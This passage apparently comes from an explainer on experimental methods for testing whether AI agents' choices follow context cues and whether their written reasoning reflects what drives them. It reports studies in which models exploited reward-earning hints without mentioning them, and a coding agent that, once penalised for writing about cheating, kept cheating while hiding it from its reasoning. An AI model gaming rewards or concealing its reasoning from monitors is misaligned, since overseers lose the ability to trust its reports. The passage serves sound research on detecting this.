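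For the context test, the experimenter could use reinforcement learning to train the agent in tasks where a cue, such as the name of its working folder, predicts which of two goals is reachable. The experimenter would then make both goals reachable and change only the folder name. The name must not suggest an instruction or what the user wants. The experimenter would also need to check that the agent expects the same outcomes under both names, and repeat the test with the goals' positions swapped.

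After a model has reasoned in writing, its output probabilities don't show how often it would choose each move, because the reasoning has usually led to one move, which then has a probability close to 1. The experimenter has to rerun the agent's reasoning from the beginning many times and count its choices.

### When written reasoning is not the reason

An agent's stated reasoning may leave out what drove its choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They trained models in six environments where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned reward. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99 percent of problems. In five of the environments, the models mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time and instead gave other arguments for the answer.

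Training on the reasoning itself can make this worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised their coding agent for writing about cheating, it cheated less at first. With more training, it went back to cheating but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

An experimenter can test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its choice by editing that reasoning, much as researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plan. Suppose the agent reads that the left branch now has a reward of 1 and writes "left ends at 1". The experimenter changes this to "left ends at 4". If the agent now goes left, the written prediction influences its choice. If it goes right without correcting the error, something other than the written prediction probably determined its choice. The experimenter could also keep the predictions but delete a sentence about which outcome is better. If the agent's choice varied with the folder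 name before the deletion but not after, the folder name had been affecting the choice through that sentence.
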